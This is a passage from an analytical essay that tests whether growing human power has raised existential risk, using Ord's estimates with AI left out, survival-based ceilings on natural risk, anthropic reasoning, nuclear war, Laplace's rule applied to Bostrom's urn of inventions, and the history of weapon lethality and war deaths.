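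A better reply is to weaken the law. Suppose that 30% of great gains in power are dangerous if the law is true, and 10% if it is false. One dangerous technology then raises the probability of the law from 50% to 75%, while each harmless one lowers its odds by only about a fifth. This weaker law fits a history in which most inventions did no lasting harm, and it is closer to what Flint means by "by default". But it also supports a weaker conclusion, since someone who was certain of it and knew nothing else about AI would put the chance that AI is dangerous at 30%.

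### Ord's estimates without AI

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* let us check how much of the rise in existential risk remains if we exclude AI. The estimates, which Aird (2020) lists in a public database, cover the hundred years from 2020. Ord gives AI a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in that time, and all natural disasters except pandemics a combined chance of 1 in 10,000. The table removes the largest human-caused dangers one after another.

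| Dangers included | Risk over 100 years | Compared with natural risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 19.0% | 1,900 times |
| Without AI (1 in 10) | 9.0% | 900 times |
| Also without engineered pandemics (1 in 30) | 5.7% | 570 times |
| Also without unforeseen human-caused dangers (1 in 30) | 2.3% | 230 times |
| Also without "other" human-caused dangers (1 in 50) | 0.32% | 32 times |
| Natural disasters only (1 in 10,000) | 0.01% | the same |

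The percentages are simple sums, so the first line is 19% rather than Ord's own total of 1 in 6, or about 17%. He rounds his figures, and adding risks counts some futures twice. If the risks are independent, the correct total is 17.8%. The difference hardly matters further down the table, where the numbers are small.

After all the removals, the risks that remain in addition to natural risk are nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, at 1 in 1,000 each, and naturally arising pandemics, at 1 in 10,000. Ord lists these pandemics separately from the other natural risks because modern travel and medicine have changed how diseases spread.

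Premise 2 passes this test, since a risk 32 times the natural level is "far higher" by any ordinary standard. But without AI and the other dangers that are mostly still to come, the rise is very small in absolute terms. Human activity then adds 0.31 percentage points to the natural risk, more than 98% less than the almost 19 points it adds when everything is included.

Ord says that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If his estimate for every human-caused or pandemic risk that remains after the audit is three times too high, and his estimate for natural risk is three times too low, the total is still about four times the natural risk. Aird suggests in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that the uncertainty may be even larger, writing that it may be reasonable to be unsure of the order of magnitude. Aird also tentatively suspects that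 the estimate for other environmental damage is too high. Without that estimate, the unadjusted total is 22 times the natural risk.

Other people's estimates vary widely. In Aird's database, a 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong puts the risk from nuclear war over a century at 0.005%, twenty times lower than Ord does, while the median answer in a 2008 conference survey was a 1% chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100. But Pamlin and Armstrong also put natural risks much lower than Ord does, so their figure for nuclear war is still about thirty times their figures for asteroids and supervolcanoes combined. The estimators therefore disagree by a factor of 200 about nuclear war but agree that it is more dangerous than natural disasters. Aird warns against making too much of this kind of agreement, because many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers.

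Ord's list may also understate existing dangers, because it counts only the direct ways each could cause catastrophe. He guesses that about a tenth of the total risk, or 1.7 percentage points, would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another this century. That is seventeen times his figure for nuclear war. But such a war could also lead to disaster by speeding up a race to build AI or bioweapons. A defender who wants to leave AI out therefore can't count all 1.7 points, and Ord doesn't break them down by cause.

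### Which dangers a defender may keep

To avoid circularity, the argument must leave out AI, but it can include other technologies that people have yet to build. Engineered pandemics are the most important of these, because including them would restore more than three percentage points of risk. Ord's reasons for rating them so highly have little to do with AI, so someone who thinks AI is harmless can accept them. As he told Wiblin and colleagues, evolution favours diseases that spread, and killing the host benefits a disease only if it helps the disease to spread. People who make a weapon, however, may be trying to kill as many people as possible, and a cult might try to kill everyone.

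A defender who keeps engineered pandemics in the argument is therefore not arguing in a circle, but is relying partly on prediction. Armies have already made biological weapons, but a pathogen able to end humanity is still a prediction, and informed people disagree widely about how likely it is. Aird's database includes a direct response to Ord from James Fodor, who put the chance of extinction from engineered pandemics over the next century at 0.0002%, less than one ten-thousandth of Ord's figure. Fodor was counting only extinction, though, and said that nobody should take such estimates very seriously. People who distrust predictions about unbuilt technologies will distrust the figures for pandemics and for AI for the same reason, so citing one in support of the other won't do much to persuade them.

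The two remaining categories, "other" and unforeseen dangers, may also contain some AI risk. Ord's "other" dangers include dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. An AI-run tyranny could fall into either category. Aird points out that Ord never says exactly what his figure for "unaligned" AI covers. It might cover only systems that seize control, or it might also cover people misusing AI or gradually handing over their power to it. Until somebody separates out the AI risk, a careful defender should leave out both categories along with AI.

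Ord reconsidered his estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones heavily and thought none had moved very far. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, and he saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI. The audit would therefore give much the same result with his later views, except that AI risk has become harder to separate from the other risks. Ord warned that language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were making it easier for malicious people to learn how to create and release pandemics. An estimate of pandemic risk made after about 2023 is therefore likely to include some AI risk, so a defender can't simply substitute it for the 2020 estimate.

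His reasons for the two clear changes fit poorly with premise 3, the claim that growing power caused the rise in risk, because none of them required humanity to become more powerful. Climate risk fell partly because people had cut emissions below what he would otherwise have expected, and partly because scientists narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He notes that the narrower range showed the danger had been smaller than people feared, but did not make anyone safer. Nuclear risk rose because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last big arms treaty between Russia and the United States was two years from expiring, and a foundation that provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction had withdrawn.

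These changes fit Flint's reply in the comments better than they fit the original post. If danger comes from power combined with poor coordination, it can rise or fall while power stays the same. Flint's evidence of poor coordination, however, was that existential risk is high, and on Ord's figures the risk excluding AI and other dangers still to come is about a third of one percent per century. Ord offers better evidence when he observes that people united against Covid for only a few months before splitting along national and political lines, and that Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little afterwards on defending against future pandemics. Someone with no opinion about AI can accept that as a sign of poor coordination. But the reply also makes the original argument somewhat less simple, since anyone predicting AI's effect on existential risk must now predict how well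 people will coordinate as well as how much power they will gain.

### The circular version and the other one

Critics are right to call one version of the argument circular, the one that relies on Flint's ten-thousand-year graph. For the years before 1945, a defender can plot almost nothing except precursors. If those precursors were dangerous because they led to AI, a person must already believe AI is dangerous to see the trend.

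The critic overlooked a way to avoid the circularity. Faraday's work also helped make nuclear weapons possible, because the factories that enriched uranium for the first bombs used enormous amounts of electricity. Someone who fears nuclear war but not AI can therefore agree that Faraday contributed to existential risk. The argument is then not circular, but precursors such as Faraday's work don't strengthen it, because all the evidence still comes from nuclear weapons. In the probability test, the law's probability would stay at 64% however many precursors the defender listed.

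The non-circular version of the argument starts in 1945 and uses only dangers that already exist. On Ord's figures, human power has raised the risk of an existential catastrophe from about 1 in 10,000 per century to about 1 in 300. A sceptic about AI has no special reason to reject that claim, and accepting it should make them somewhat more worried about AI. But a single increase, after millennia in which the risk hardly changed, supports a general law much less than a steady trend would. Nuclear weapons account for only a third of the human-caused risk, and Ord concedes that there is no known scientific pathway by which an all-out war with present arsenals would lead to human extinction.

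## What humanity's survival so far shows

Premise 2 of Flint's argument compares the hazard rate of a few thousand years ago with the hazard rate now, leaving AI out. Humanity has survived both periods so far, and people draw opposite lessons from that. Some conclude that nature has never been very dangerous, so most of today's danger must be new. Hundreds of thousands of years of survival support that conclusion. Others conclude that today's danger can't be very great because no technology has ever destroyed us, but for nuclear weapons that record covers only eighty-one years.

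### A ceiling on natural risk

People with skeletons much like ours lived in Ethiopia about 200,000 years ago. If their descendants faced a constant natural hazard rate of h a year, the chance of surviving for t years was:

probability of survival = exp(−h × t)

With h at 1 in 14,000 a year and t at 200,000 years, h × t is about 14.3 and the probability of survival is about six in ten million. If the natural hazard were that high, our ancestors would have been extraordinarily lucky. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, conclude that the hazard is almost certainly lower. They also give a less cautious figure of 1 in 87,000 a year. That hazard would have left a 10% chance of surviving this long, so anything higher is unlikely, though far from impossible.

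Both figures are upper limits, so the true hazard could be much lower. If a hazard would have given humanity a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, the probability that the hazard is that high isn't necessarily one in a million, because it also depends on how plausible such a hazard was to begin with. The method's great advantage over adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars is that it also covers natural dangers nobody has discovered, since humanity has been exposed to those for 200,000 years too.

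The longer record of the genus *Homo*, which includes our species and its closest extinct relatives, gives a lower upper bound. The genus is about two million years old, so the same 10% standard puts the extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year. This figure assumes that early members of the genus faced the same risk as we do. A genus is also less likely to go extinct than a single species, and *Homo* survived although several of its species died out.

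The lifespans of those species provide a check. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a median of about 620,000 years for hominins, the group made up of humans and their extinct relatives. If the risk of extinction was constant, it was roughly 1 in 900,000 a year. The highest rate they cite for mammals is about 1 in 560,000 a year, and humans are probably safer than most mammals because they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything.

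Whether Premise 2 holds depends on which ceiling one accepts. Excluding AI and the other dangers that are mostly still to come, the human activities on Ord's list add about 0.31 percentage points of risk per century. That is 27 times the ceiling from the two-million-year record, but less than three times the 10% ceiling from the 200,000-year record and less than half of the near-certain one. A defender of the premise therefore needs the longer record or the evidence from other species to say that risk is "far higher" than it used to be.

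The ceilings apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. A disease that would once have died out in one valley can now travel by air, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports a similar concern from Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, that the figure of 1 in 870,000 ignores how old threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. This is a good reason not to use the figure for today's total risk, but it does not weaken premise 2. If a natural disease now had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions would have made it at least 14 times more dangerous, and Flint could count the increase as a result of human power.

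### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Flint's reply that we wouldn't be here if an existential catastrophe had happened also seems to undermine the upper limits on natural risk, because every species that studies its own past finds that it has survived. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, try to measure the bias. They suppose that over a million years there is a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, and that humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets in this position, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Observers who relied on such records would put the risk at 9% instead of 50%. The error grows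 as the event becomes deadlier, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that past records should give us no confidence at all about events that would certainly kill everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this worry is misplaced. Our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, even if we could not easily have had other evidence. The 9% figure leaves out the 450 planets where everybody died because anyone alive knows they are not on one of them.

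Suppose an observer in the example thinks it equally likely that eruptions are as common as described or that they never happen, and then finds no eruption in the geological record. Of 1,000 planets, 500 produce an observer with a clean record if eruptions are common, and all 1,000 do if eruptions never happen. The probability that eruptions are common therefore drops from 50% to 500 / 1,500, or 33%. An observer who counted only inhabited planets would compare 500 out of 550 with 1,000 out of 1,000, and the probability would drop only to 48%.

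The observer would also reach the lower figure for a harmless event with the same odds, such as a rainstorm. On Thomas's account, survival is evidence that deadly events are rare. But among survivors, the true rate is higher than the record suggests. These two effects cancel out, so the record is a fair guide.

The philosophical dispute is not quite over. When Rose (2024) posted *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* for discussion, Philip Trammell, co-author of *Existential Risk and Growth*, tested the argument against the two main theories of how to reason from one's own existence. One theory treats you as a random draw from all the observers who actually exist, and the other from all who might have existed. Trammell considered an observer who initially thinks an annual risk of one in two and one of one in ten are equally likely. In the simplest case, both theories tell an observer who has survived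 a year to lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 36%, the same update they would make if the risk were only of rain.

Lukas Finnveden, another participant, found that the theories differ if there are two planets, but only slightly, giving 38.5% and 35.7%. The bias is large only if one compares oneself solely with people at the same stage of their own civilisation's history, which ignores that many civilisations never reach that stage. Neither participant knew of anyone who had defended such a rule.

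Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested their ceilings another way, by assuming that a species must pass through a further step, such as language or science, before it can study its own past. Even if that step normally takes far longer than 200,000 years, their near-certain ceiling rises only from 1 in 14,000 a year to about 1 in 12,000. This is because the few species that survived a very dangerous world long enough to do science would have done it unusually early. If species typically lasted 1,000 years, their scientists would look back on about 1,000 years of history, far less than humanity's 200,000.

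The bias is serious only if the step could hardly have come earlier. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues doubt this, because artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. They also cite the fossil record, which depends much less on our own survival and contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million years. Nature could still have been somewhat more dangerous than the record suggests, but a hazard anywhere near 1 in 14,000 a year would be hard to reconcile with this evidence.

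### The years since 1945

The same formula gives a very different result for the nuclear age. If the hazard rate had been 3.7% a year since 1945, humanity would still have had about a 5% chance of surviving the 81 years to 2026. A hazard rate that high would make a catastrophe almost certain within a century or two, yet our survival since 1945 is only just enough to count as evidence against it.

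| Record of survival | Years | Hazard that leaves a 10% chance of surviving | Hazard that leaves a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, from Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| Modern humans, from Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Since the split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
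| The nuclear age | 81 | 1 in 35 | 1 in 6 |

A short record helps even less in choosing between realistic figures. Humanity would have had a 99.99% chance of surviving the past 81 years if the hazard were still at Ord's natural level of 1 in 10,000 per century, and a 99.7% chance if human activity had raised it to 1 in 300 per century. Because survival was so likely either way, it shifts the odds between the two figures by only about a quarter of one percent. Humanity would have to survive about 90,000 years at a hazard of 1 in 300 per century to rule out that figure by survival alone, even at the modest 5% standard.

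The dispute about selection effects hardly matters for the period since 1945, because survival over that period provides so little evidence anyway. It can't reassure people who fear nuclear weapons or support premise 2. Anyone defending that premise has to show in some other way that the weapons raised the hazard rate.

### Nuclear weapons as the test case

The fear that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere dates from 1942, three years before the first test. During discussions at Berkeley about a possible hydrogen bomb, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, one of the bomb project's leaders. Teller recalled in an interview for Web of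 Stories that Compton thought it serious enough to be one of the main arguments for giving the project a separate site.

Other physicists were never worried. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes Hans Bethe as saying in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's work. A detailed 1946 report by Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, found that at any temperature the heated air would lose more energy as radiation than it gained from fusion, so the reaction would die out. The report still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

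People often say that Compton approved the first atomic bomb test after putting the odds of disaster at slightly under one in three million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* traces the figure to Compton's interview with the writer Pearl Buck. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and there had been "no chance whatever". If Bethe was right, the test did not add to the actual hazard rate.

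The real danger is nuclear war, and its contribution to the hazard rate has two parts:

hazard from nuclear war = probability of a war each year × probability that a war leads to an existential catastrophe

Near misses leave records, so there is some evidence about the first part. At about three o'clock one morning in 1979, screens at four American command centres showed many incoming Soviet warheads. Officers had only minutes to decide whether to respond before the attack would destroy most of their own missiles. They checked the raw data from the early-warning systems and found no missiles. Somebody had accidentally fed a realistic simulation of an attack into the live system. The US Department of Defense has also published summaries of 32 accidents involving its nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, but counting these accidents as near-launches would exaggerate how often war was close.

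None of this yields a precise rate. The world would have had a 44% chance of avoiding nuclear war between 1945 and 2026 if the annual probability were 1%, and a 92% chance if it were 0.1%, so the absence of nuclear war is consistent with both. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, as they suppose, the extinction risk in 1962 was more than four times their near-certain upper bound on natural extinction risk.

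Premise 2, however, is about an average over a long period, and 1962 was an exceptional year. The lower of Kennedy's odds, spread over all 81 years, gives a hazard of about 1 in 240,000 a year from that one crisis. This is more than three times the ceiling from the two-million-year record, but below both ceilings from the 200,000-year record. The estimate also depends on the figure of one war in a thousand, which is only an illustration.

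Nuclear winter is the most likely way for a war to threaten the whole species, because crops could fail across much of the world for years. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that modellers disagree about how severe it would be. Xia and colleagues estimate that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between Russia and the United States more than 5 billion. Reisner and colleagues predict milder effects because they expect fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely.

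Even in the grimmer forecast, billions of people survive. They could fish, build greenhouses and plant hardier crops, and some countries, such as New Zealand, are far from any likely target. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins judge that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave humanity much less able to deal with other threats.

But even if a major nuclear war is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, nuclear weapons could still add more to the hazard rate than nature does, because the natural hazard is so small. If the natural hazard is 1 in 870,000 a year and the probability of a major nuclear war is 1% a year, nuclear weapons add more than nature does if more than about one such war in 9,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe. They add ten times as much if about one in 900 would. If the probability of war is only 0.1% a year, these thresholds become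 one in 900 and one in 90.

A sceptic who denies that nuclear weapons raised existential risk at all has to be extremely confident that humanity would survive a nuclear war and eventually recover. Someone who gives the severe climate models only a 10% chance of being right, and thinks that one severe nuclear winter in 500 would lead to permanent collapse, is still estimating that one nuclear war in 5,000 would do so. It's hard to justify being much more confident of recovery than that while modellers still disagree about the soot. The claim that nuclear weapons made existential risk *far* higher is much easier to doubt, because it depends on estimates of rare outcomes that nobody can test.

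### The urn of inventions

The essay *Red teaming existential risk from AI* draws the opposite lesson from history. It argues that good forecasts start from base rates, that the base rate of human extinction is zero, and that any estimate of the existential threat from technology "ought to start from zero". It grants that the past is a limited guide to the future. But zero past extinctions don't make the probability of extinction zero, just as an insurer with no claims in its first month still has reason to charge for its policies.

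How much humanity's survival so far should reassure us depends on how many inventions we have survived, and that depends on how we count them. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back, because we can't un-invent things.

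The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for problems of this kind. Let p be the fraction of black balls in the urn, and suppose that before the first draw every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n draws without a black ball, each value has a weight of (1 − p)^n, so high values lose ground quickly. The probability that the next ball is black is the weighted average of p:

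∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2), with both integrals from 0 to 1

If we count ten great inventions, such as farming, writing, printing and electricity, the probability that the next one is black is 1/12, or about 8%. If we count 10,000 smaller inventions, it is 0.01%. If we count only the four great transitions that Ord identifies, it is 17%. Bostrom's definition of technology includes scientific ideas, ideologies and ways of organising institutions, so the count could be in the millions.

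History can't tell us which count is correct, but the gap between the answers is partly an illusion. With a count of ten, the next ball is an upheaval on the scale of farming. With a count of 10,000, it may be a better zip. To compare the two fairly, we have to ask about the same amount of future progress. On Laplace's assumptions, the probability of at least one black ball in the next m draws is:

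m/(n + m + 1)

If each great invention consists of 1,000 small ones, the next great invention can be counted as one draw after ten, with a risk of 8.3%, or as 1,000 draws after 10,000, with a risk of 9.1%, so the method of counting now makes little difference. The risk depends instead on how much progress AI amounts to compared with all the progress before it. If AI is equal to all past inventions combined, the risk is about 50% by either count. If it is one more small invention among thousands, the risk is 0.01%, but someone who sees AI that way has already rejected premise 5, that AI will bring a quick gain in human power.

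None of these percentages is a serious estimate of the danger from AI. Laplace's starting assumption implies that the first invention had a 50% chance of being fatal, which is absurd for a stone tool, and after only ten draws that assumption still strongly affects the answer. The rule also assumes that every draw comes from the same mixture of balls, whereas Flint's premise 4 implies that inventions which give people more power are more likely to be dangerous. If that premise is right, thousands of harmless ploughs and looms provide little evidence about engineered viruses.

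A commenter on *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* suggests that the mixture could also improve, because some white balls (beneficial technologies) make those still in the urn less dangerous. The commenter's example is a century of medical advances, which have reduced the danger of a man-made pandemic. This is a sensible amendment, but a pathogen needs to be released only once, and a vaccine can't protect people until it has been manufactured, transported and accepted by them.

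Laplace's rule also ignores some of the evidence, because it has only two outcomes and so counts nuclear weapons as a safe draw, just like the bicycle. Bostrom classes them as a grey ball and argues that we avoided a black one by luck. Nuclear bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines a world where sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass was enough. Students could then have destroyed cities, and no government could have collected all the glass. The physicists who first thought of a chain reaction had no control over how hard a bomb would be to make, and they could not have known in advance.

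Flint's remark about survivors overlooks one strength of the record. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is well below extinction, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. A disaster of that size would have left billions of witnesses, so its absence is evidence that no invention has yet been that destructive to its inventors. Inventions have been that destructive to other peoples, though. Bostrom notes that the ships and weapons with which Europeans crossed the oceans were something like a black ball for many of the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.

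### Protection from natural hazards

Technology also removes dangers, as the first person to complain under Flint's post pointed out, and a defender of premise 2 has to subtract this benefit. But the reduction in natural risk can't be larger than the natural risk humanity faced to begin with.

At the ceiling of 1 in 870,000 a year, natural risk is about 0.011 percentage points per century, so perfect protection from every asteroid, volcano and exploding star would remove only that much. Ord's estimate for nuclear war alone is 0.1 points, about nine times as large. If we accept only the 10% ceiling from the 200,000-year record, however, natural risk could be as high as 0.115 points, and perfect protection could remove slightly more risk than nuclear war adds. The objection therefore has some force if we distrust the longer record and the evidence from other species, but very little otherwise.

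Actual protection is also far from perfect. Nobody can stop a supervolcano, although food reserves and trade might help people survive one. Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could cause human extinction. Asteroids support the objection best. In 2022, NASA changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that astronomers have worked out the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and they cite an estimate of a 1 in 120,000 chance of one hitting the Earth in the coming century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an average of one such impact every 500,000 years, which would mean a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century.

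Tracking asteroids greatly reduced the estimated risk but not the actual risk, because the tracked asteroids were going to miss us anyway. Only deflecting an asteroid that is on course to hit Earth reduces the actual risk. Most impacts of this size would probably not threaten extinction. Asteroids more than five kilometres across are more dangerous, but they hit Earth about once every six million years, so a perfect defence against them would remove a risk of about 1 in 60,000 per century.

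Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave protection from natural disasters out of their models and note that including it would only strengthen their case for faster technological progress. They consider total future risk, and the benefit of this protection is much larger on that timescale because natural hazards that hardly matter over a century add up over a million years.

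## Whether greater power has meant greater harm

According to Premise 3, existential risk has risen because human power has grown. So far, the main support for this is the single jump in 1945. Weapons allow a broader test, because people build them to do harm and armies have kept some records of weapons and casualties. If more power generally means more harm, deadlier weapons should have led to deadlier wars.

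### How deadly a weapon could be

In 1964 the military historian Trevor Dupuy led a study for the US Army that tried to place every important weapon since antiquity on a single scale. One of its volumes, the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), defines lethality as a weapon's inherent ability to kill people or disable equipment in a given time. For most weapons, Dupuy multiplied six numbers:

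lethality index = strikes per hour × targets per strike × chance that a hit disables the target × range factor × accuracy × reliability

The range factor is 1 plus the square root of the effective range in thousands of yards, so each extra yard adds less than the one before. For tanks and aircraft, Dupuy added up the indices of the weapons on board, multiplied the total by the square root of the machine's speed, and adjusted for how much damage it could withstand. A longbow could shoot 100 arrows an hour, each at one man. Its index is 34, given a 0.3 chance of disabling him, a range factor of 1.5, accuracy of 0.8 and reliability of 0.95.

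| Weapon | Lethality index |
|---|---|
| Sword or pike | 20 |
| Longbow | 34 |
| Arquebus (an early gun) | 10 |
| 18th-century flintlock musket | 47 |
| 18th-century 12-pounder cannon | 3,970 |
| Mid-19th-century rifle | 154 |
| First World War machine gun | 12,730 |
| French 75 mm field gun | 340,000 |
| Second World War fighter-bomber | 3,037,900 |
| 20-kiloton nuclear airburst | 48,550,000 |
| One-megaton nuclear airburst | 661,500,000 |

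By Dupuy's index, the best weapon of the eighteenth century was about 200 times as lethal as a sword, and a one-megaton bomb is over 160,000 times as lethal as that eighteenth-century weapon. Dupuy admitted that many of the inputs are guesses. The nuclear figures count only blast, not heat or radiation. Dupuy also assumed that the targets are standing in a crowd with four square feet each, which is about seven million people per square mile, or roughly a hundred times as crowded as Manhattan. The index therefore measures what a weapon could do to people who made no attempt to avoid it.

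### Deadlier weapons, lower casualty rates

Actual casualty rates fell, however. *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes* (Yigit, 2000) uses a database of 660 battles between 1600 and 1982 to calculate the average share of an army lost per day of fighting. In the seventeenth-century wars, attackers lost about 18% of their men per day and defenders 26%. Between 1920 and 1973, attackers lost 1.4% and defenders 4.4%. Despite the overall decline, rates rose during the Napoleonic Wars and around the time of the American Civil War.

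Lawrence explains in *Dispersion versus Lethality* that soldiers spread out, opened fire from further away and made more use of cover, and that these changes more than offset the improvement in weapons. Dupuy's team estimated how much ground a typical force of 100,000 men occupied in each of four wars, and added up the lethality of all its weapons. Dividing total lethality by area shows how concentrated the firepower was.

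| War | Total lethality index | Area (square miles) | Index per square mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 5.5 million | 8 | 0.7 million |
| American Civil War | 14.3 million | 10 | 1.4 million |
| First World War | 232.8 million | 140 | 1.7 million |
| Second World War | 1,280.5 million | 1,727 | 0.7 million |

Between Napoleon's time and the Second World War, an army's firepower grew about 230-fold, but the area it occupied grew almost as much, so firepower per square mile was about the same at the end as at the start. In the two wars studied in between, it was at least twice as high. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Final Report on Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964) attributes the heavy casualties and stalemates of those two wars to new weapons that commanders had not yet learned to handle. Armies usually took about twenty years to absorb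 a new weapon fully, and this delay had hardly changed in a century, although inventors were producing weapons faster. Four wars and a rough index are too little evidence to establish a law, but they suggest that a gain in power is most dangerous before people have adjusted to it.

A lower casualty rate didn't necessarily mean less harm, because armies had grown and battles had become longer. In Yigit's data, the average First World War battle lasted eight days and caused about 43,000 casualties for the attacker and 39,000 for the defender. Yigit also found that larger units tend to lose a smaller share of their men, partly because more of them work in support and never fight. Losses in the most intense fighting were as bad as ever. According to the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, heavily engaged American units lost about 20% of their men per day in October 1918, and 18%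 in Normandy in July 1944.

### The nuclear exception

Dupuy concluded that a new weapon had almost never changed the balance of power until someone worked out new tactics for it. The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* quotes a 1980 book in which he made one exception, for strategic nuclear weapons. He said these had changed international relations simply by existing, though their effects "have yet to be tested in war."

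The usual ways of adapting to new weapons don't work well against nuclear weapons. An army can spread out from 12,000 men per square mile to 58, but a city can't disperse that way. Armies also learned to survive new weapons mainly by fighting with them, and the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization lists battlefield experience as one of three conditions for absorbing a weapon, along with imaginative leaders and a well-coordinated national effort. Generals learned how to face machine guns in the First World War, with enormous loss of life, and could use the lesson in the next war. After an all-out nuclear war, there might be nobody in a position to use what the survivors had learned.

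Past recoveries are not very reassuring either. The historian Theodore Ropp, who wrote part of the 1964 study, thought we know little about "what punishment modern industrial societies can suffer and still remain viable." He pointed out that the economies that recovered from the two world wars received massive support from places the fighting had not damaged. After a nuclear winter, there might be too few such places, or none.

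### What the death tolls show

Battles are only part of war, so a fairer test of premise 3 would count everyone killed. The best-known count is by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the centuries. *Resources*, a news round-up from the same year, reports an even sharper fall in recent decades, with annual battle deaths worldwide down by more than 90% since the late 1940s. It lists more accurate munitions among the possible reasons, which would mean better weapons sometimes reduced the harm.

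Pinker's long-run decline depends partly on measuring deaths as a share of the world's population. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, object that this inflates the wars of the distant past. They list about 13 million deaths for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, when the world had about 240 million people, and 73 million for the Second World War, when it had 2.3 billion. Scaled to the 2015 population of 7.2 billion, the rebellion's toll becomes 389 million and the world war's 228 million. But the figure for the rebellion comes largely from tax records, which may have shrunk because fewer officials were left to count people. Cirillo and Taleb think the true toll could be ten times smaller, which would make the world war the deadlier of the two even as a share of population.

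Both ways of counting are defensible. A person's chance of dying in a war depends on the share of people killed. But *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) points out that dividing by world population assumes that more people means proportionally more violence, so that a baby boom in Canada would make a war in Yemen worse. The population has grown so fast in the past 200 years that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, even if the wars have not changed.

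The more serious difficulty is that a few enormous wars account for a large part of the deaths. Clauset studied the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and found that the sizes of the larger ones fit a power law:

probability that a war kills more than x soldiers ∝ x^(−0.53)

Under this rule, a war ten times as large is only about 3.4 times as rare, since 10^0.53 is 3.4. Human heights vary much less. Clauset calculates that if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, most people would be tiny, but one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past these people in a line could see thousands of short ones and conclude that people were getting shorter.

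On Clauset's figures, a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, about 16.6 million, should occur roughly once every 161 years. Such wars would average about 103,000 battle deaths per year, but in nearly every year they cause none, so a few quiet decades are weak evidence about the long-run average. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that even the average in the historical record is too low, because the record is too short to contain the worst wars that could happen. They estimate that the true average size of a large war is at least 1.5 times the recorded average.

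Clauset tested whether the decades since 1945 have been unusually peaceful. Large wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began about every six years from 1823 to 1939 and about every thirteen years from 1940 to 2003. This decline could be due to chance. When Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying danger never changed, 62% of them contained a peace at least as long and as quiet. The present pattern would have to last about another hundred years to be good evidence of change by the usual statistical standard.

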